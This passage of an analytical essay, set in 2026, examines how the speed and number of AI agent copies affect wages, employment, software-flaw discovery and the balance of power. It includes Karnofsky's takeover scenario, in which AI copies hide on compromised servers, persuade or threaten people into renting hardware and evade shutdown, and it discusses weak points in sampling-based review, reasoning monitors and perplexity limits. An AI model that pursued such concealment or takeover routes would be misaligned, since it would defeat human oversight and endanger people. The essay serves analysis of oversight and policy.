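On this view, the millions of copies don't have to be geniuses. A model that could do only what a typical office employee can do would still greatly increase output if companies could run a hundred million copies of it. The usual argument for explosive growth also depends on the number of workers. As Epoch AI explains elsewhere, people can't double their own numbers every year, but they can double the number of AI chips.

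One objection is that official statistics undercount the benefits of research, because many go to people who didn't pay for it. Epoch AI replies that even if research caused all the growth in output that labour and equipment don't explain, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, compared with 0.6% for a 1% increase in labour. But this compares equal percentage increases, and research could still matter more if AI multiplied research effort a thousand times more than it multiplied ordinary labour.

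Epoch AI also predicted that AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research, because researchers do much more than reason. It listed 14 tasks of medical scientists and judged that only 6 required abstract reasoning alone. The most important task on the list was following safety procedures with toxic materials. The argument is good for laboratory science, but the opposite has happened in subjects without laboratories. AI solved famous problems in mathematics in 2026, while most office workers still had their jobs.

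### Wages when employers can copy workers

When wages in a profession rise, more people train for it, which takes years, whereas an operator can start another copy of a model in moments. If the copy does a job as well as a person and employers don't mind which they get, nobody will pay the person more than it costs to run the copy.

That cost can already be low. The roughly 500,000 tokens that Chan and colleagues allow for a day of a researcher's work cost $25 at GPT-6 Astra's list price. If the price fell fourfold a year, the same tokens would cost about $1.60 after two years. Today's models can't yet replace a whole researcher, so for now this limit applies only to the parts of the job they do well.

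While chips are scarce, people can earn a living even at jobs that AI does better. Suppose an hour of computing earns $60 in its most valuable use, and a copy of the AI can do in ten minutes what a clerk does in an hour. Those ten minutes could earn $10 elsewhere, so an employer will pay the clerk up to $10 an hour. If chips become so plentiful, and copies so numerous, that another hour of computing earns only $6, the clerk's wage can't exceed $1 an hour, even though each copy is no better at the job than before.

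People whose work AI can't do may earn more. If a million copies are designing experiments, a technician who can carry them out becomes very valuable. A model at the level of a typical person could therefore lower typical wages and raise top experts' wages, at least until models match the experts too.

RAND compares two extreme cases. If AI remains a tool that makes people more productive, workers can share in the gains. If agents match people at their tasks and can replicate themselves, total output could rise enormously while wages fall and most of the income goes to whoever owns the chips. Manual workers would have longer to adjust, because someone has to build each robot. But MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a $100,000 robot that could do a $50,000-a-year job around the clock would replace about five workers and pay for itself in under six months.

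### Output and jobs in 2026

So far, the measured effects are much smaller. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imports. Including the effects of the stock-market boom raises the figure to about 0.6%. This increase comes from people building and investing in AI, not from work that agents do. Furman described the signs of higher productivity from AI as "debatable and not large".

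If a 1% increase in labour raises output by 0.6%, doubling the effective workforce would raise output by about half. Output has not grown by anything close to that. Evidently, either agents still replace only a small part of what workers do, or companies haven't yet found ways to use them for more.

Employment has changed more clearly, though the cause is uncertain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports a finding by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly reduced white-collar staff by not hiring people rather than by laying them off.

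The report names AI as a possible cause. Copies that do part of a job could well have this effect, since a company can leave a post empty more easily than it can dismiss someone. But AI probably doesn't explain the early part of the decline, because April 2023 was only a month after the release of GPT-4, which could not do long tasks by itself. Employers may also have hired too many people just after the pandemic.

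Even if AI caused the whole gap, the hours in 1.5 million jobs are about 1% of the lowest estimate of what agents could supply on chips made through 2027. Much of that hardware has yet to ship, and companies may take years to reorganise their work around agents. Factories likewise gained little from electric motors until owners changed the layout of their buildings.

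## How speed and number shift power, seen in software security

AI agents have so far changed software security more clearly than wages or output. Programs contain mistakes that attackers can exploit, usually called flaws or vulnerabilities. A public catalogue gives each known flaw a CVE number. People searched for flaws long before AI could help, but in 2026 AI let them search far more.

By 13 November, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new software flaws for the year, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. CVE.ICU, which keeps its own count, had recorded slightly fewer, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. In September, experts still expected about 96,000 for the full year.

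Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching with AI. Anthropic's programme, Glasswing, accounted for only 442 of the flaws, or about 0.5%, so the increase came mostly from many separate companies and researchers. The models also improved during the year, and Google's researchers say AI is changing which types of flaws people find, so more searching is only part of the explanation. But people already knew how to do this work, and they were suddenly getting more than twice as much of it done.

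### Why fixing fell behind

Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft controls its own code and has a large staff to repair it, but much of the world's software depends on small groups of maintainers, some of them volunteers.

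Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% were marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, since some reports were probably recent and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger.

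Many agents can search for flaws in parallel, each examining a different program, and one success among many attempts is enough. To fix a flaw, someone who knows the program has to confirm the report, change the code without breaking anything else, test the new version and release it. Everyone who uses the program then has to install the new version.

AI can do part of this work too. Genewein and colleagues mention an OpenAI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted the repairs. But maintainers still have to decide whether to accept each repair. If they can handle 10 reports a week and agents send 50, about 2,100 reports will be waiting after a year. If the number of agents doubles, about 4,700 will be waiting, and the maintainers will have fixed no more flaws.

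Maintainers and security teams can at least choose which flaws to fix first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends judging flaws by whether attackers are already using them and what damage they could do, instead of by severity scores. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws. Nobody knows reliably in advance which ones those will be, but a team that did could ignore roughly 70 flaws for every one it fixed.

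### Which side gains

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% during the surge, so the number exploited has roughly doubled, from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. Google's count is much lower, presumably because it uses a stricter standard, but its monthly average also rose, by about two thirds. Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026.

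Defenders may still have gained more from AI than attackers, at least at first. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quoted a VulnCheck researcher as saying that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Google's analysts think attackers have mainly become faster at exploiting flaws that are already public. In one case, one group was exploiting a flaw within four days of its publication, and five more had joined within a week.

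The surge therefore favours organisations that install fixes within days and hurts those that take months. Publishing a flaw helps both the people who need to fix it and the people who want to exploit it, and the result depends on who acts first.

If defenders could fix flaws as fast as they were found, more searching should eventually favour them, because a program contains a limited number of flaws. Copies of one model also tend to find and miss the same flaws. This overlap is a weakness in research, but it helps a defender who searches first, because an attacker with the same model will mostly find flaws the defender has already found.

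Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one. If defenders have fixed half of them, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one unfixed flaw. If they have fixed 95, the attacker's chance is still about 41%. Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper AI to make both sides search much more, so defenders cannot rely on attackers searching only as much as they do today.

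### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In software security, AI has shifted power between groups of people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that large numbers of AI systems could also overpower people altogether. He considers what would happen if systems that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do worked together against humanity, for whatever reason. He sets aside the usual worry about an AI far cleverer than any person.

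The argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumes that training the first human-level system takes $10^{30}$ operations and that each copy needs $10^{14}$ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run copies for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years},$$

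or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and could find ways to run more copies on each chip, so there might be billions of them. Each might have the skills of a well-paid engineer or trader, so their combined economy could become at least as large as the human one. Karnofsky compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, which would worry us even if none of them were a genius.

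If this is right, being more productive is enough to make AI dangerous. The copies would not need a single idea beyond human reach.

The estimate of 300 million copies depends heavily on the assumed size of the training run. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. At Karnofsky's figure for the computing each copy needs, $10^{26}$ operations would run only about 32,000 copies for a year. Companies now have much more computing power than one training run uses, but by Li and Bye's estimate, even the chips made worldwide through 2027 could run at most 171 million agents using today's best models. A single company could not soon run 300 million copies unless each copy needed much less computing.

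### Hardware that people control

Karnofsky argues that the copies would probably wait until they had some hardware that was safe from shutdown, because people could otherwise switch off their servers. They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. Security flaws could help them hide, and Karnofsky assumes that such flaws are widespread. The 2026 totals support that assumption, though they also show that defenders are finding flaws in large numbers.

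A huge population of copies would be harder to hide than a small one. An H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second, so it could run at most ten of Karnofsky's copies. Three hundred million copies would need at least 30 million H100s. People would notice that many chips drawing about 21 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. A hundred thousand copies would need only 10,000 chips and 7 megawatts, which might go unnoticed among ordinary data centres.

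The objection also gets weaker over time. If better methods keep cutting the computing a task needs to a third each year, then after five years all 300 million would fit on about 120,000 H100s. By then, companies might also depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would harm them badly.

Karnofsky thinks running only a few copies would not remove the danger either. He quotes Carl Shulman's description of a world with plenty of chips and few AI systems: "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single copy that got access to enough servers could make many more.

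### Copies with different aims

Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity if they all tried to, but he gives no reason to think they would try. When critics suggest that many companies and governments with AI would balance one another, he answers that what matters is the total strength of AI compared with people. That answer works only if AI systems from different developers side with one another against people, which is what the critics doubt.

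The answer is more convincing for copies of one model, because if training gave one of them a harmful aim, the others would probably have it too. If training succeeded, nearly all of them would be on people's side. Having many copies therefore makes either outcome more extreme. Copies can still behave differently because of what they have read and done, as the agents that rebuilt pandoc did, but nobody has shown that this would keep them from sharing a harmful aim.

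Well-behaved systems might stop hostile ones. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* points out that this would have to work every time, because each new system must either be safe or meet others that can stop it. Success would also depend on whether attack is easier than defence. In software security, defenders have AI at least as good as the attackers' but still leave many known flaws unfixed, so more copies on the defending side are not enough if defence also depends on slower work by people.

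### Reviewing work done at machine speed

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before any attempt to seize power, but compares them to those before a civil war, when peace may turn to fighting very quickly. People would also have to notice the signs among everything else the copies were doing.

A person reads about 250 words a minute. It would take ten people reading constantly to keep up with one agent at GPT-6 Astra's ordinary speed, and 135 to keep up with one running at 750 tokens per second. One person would need more than 3,000 working years to read the 130 billion tokens from the Navier–Stokes run.

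Reviewers can read a random sample, but this mostly catches frequent problems. If they check 1% of an agent's actions, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one harmful action if there are 100, but a 1% chance if there is only one. A single harmful action may do serious damage if it changes a bank's records or copies a model's weights to another computer.

People can also require an agent to wait for approval before it does anything important. For a copy that thinks 50 times as fast as a person, waiting an hour is like waiting two days. A company whose competitors don't wait will be tempted to drop the requirement, and so will a defender whose attackers need only days to exploit a new flaw. Approval works best for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, because an hour's delay does little harm compared with a mistake.

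For everything else, companies have to use AI to watch AI. A common kind of monitor reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Monitors can run as fast as the agents and in as many copies, but a monitor built from the same model may miss the same things. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects today's main methods of checking models to become less reliable as models improve, partly because models increasingly recognise when people are testing them.

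Outsiders know little about how well this works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes regular figures on how well people oversee agents' actions, how much AI research is done by AI, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems. That should make the figures more trustworthy, but evaluators who have to read the agents' work face the same problem of volume as the company's own staff.

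### The advantage of owning more chips

Monitors need chips too, so whoever controls the chips has to decide how many to use for watching agents and how many for running them.

If two companies have equally good models and one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies, but it cannot make each copy ten times as fast. How much the extra copies help depends on the work. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.5, they would make research only about three times as fast. When looking for software flaws, they would do ten times as much searching. If both companies searched the same program at random, the one with more chips would find any given flaw first about 91% of the time.

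A shortage of chips increases this power. Sevilla finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, so owners can choose whom to serve or keep the best use of their chips for themselves. A government that wanted a million agents to check its hospitals' software might have to outbid companies that wanted them for something else.

*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, June 2026) warns against a future in which a few institutions control most of AI's capability. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, and Pachocki want to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI", and they want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when necessary. Personal AGIs would spread access to ability widely but could leave power very unequal, since a person with one copy would still be dealing with companies that had millions of copies of the same model.

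### Limiting capability by perplexity

Governments have mostly tried to regulate advanced AI by how large or capable a model is. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) observed that laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were largely based on the assumption that AI would improve through more pre-training, while companies were already turning to models that reason for longer when answering.

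On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that developers could share. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of $p_i$, then over $n$ tokens

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

$L$ is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and lower values are better. A model that always narrowed the next token to two equally likely options would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

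Pachocki argues that new abilities come mainly from better prediction and expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test text. He therefore wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to exceed a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

OpenAI also published log-perplexity scores for 13 of its models on unseen code from its own software. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the scores fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small. He doubts the philosopher Toby Ord's suspicion that the sudden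 change comes from how OpenAI measured the scores.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before each step. Downes (2026) called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits", presumably because each limit is replaced by a higher one.

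Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own curve and offering to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, and points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports two of Anthropic's concerns. A limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own difficulties in getting models to do what people intend. Developers could also use the time to find better ways to train models. To show how much loss can leave out, Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart.

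In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast (plausibly 35% to 75% as fast) as among the best open models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for them, especially if a limit gave them a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

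Developers would also have to agree on how to compare scores. The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models are equally uncertain about a passage, each with a total log loss of 100. If one splits it into 125 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 0.5. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

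Gaming a perplexity limit would be harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it seem weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, though worse than other ways of slowing AI down.

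### Whether such a limit would restrict speed or number

A model's perplexity does not depend on how fast it runs or how many copies exist. It seems that a company could therefore stay within the limit while adding chips, copies and speed, though this is an inference from the definition and not part of OpenAI's proposal. The models that found this year's flaws would satisfy any limit set at or above the present level, and their users could double the amount of searching without training anything new.

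A limit on perplexity might even encourage companies to run models faster and in more copies, since those that could not lower perplexity further would have more reason to reach the permitted level with smaller models. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a model with a ninth of the weights could run up to three times as fast, and the same chips could run roughly nine times as many copies. Ivanov comes close to this point when he mentions computing at the time of use as one of the few ways left to improve under a limit.

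Limits on how companies use their chips would have a more direct effect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which companies log all their computing so that auditors can check how much of it goes into making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Such limits would reduce the number of copies that do AI research, but they would not stop a customer from renting a million agents to search for software flaws.

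Regulators could instead test what a large group of copies achieves on a fixed budget, which fits Genewein and colleagues' view that millions of copies can count as one system. This test would cover speed and number as well as ability, but it would be expensive and its result would become outdated. If the cost of running a model falls fourfold a year, the same budget buys sixteen times as much work after two years, so a model could be under the limit in 2026 and over it in 2028 with the same weights.
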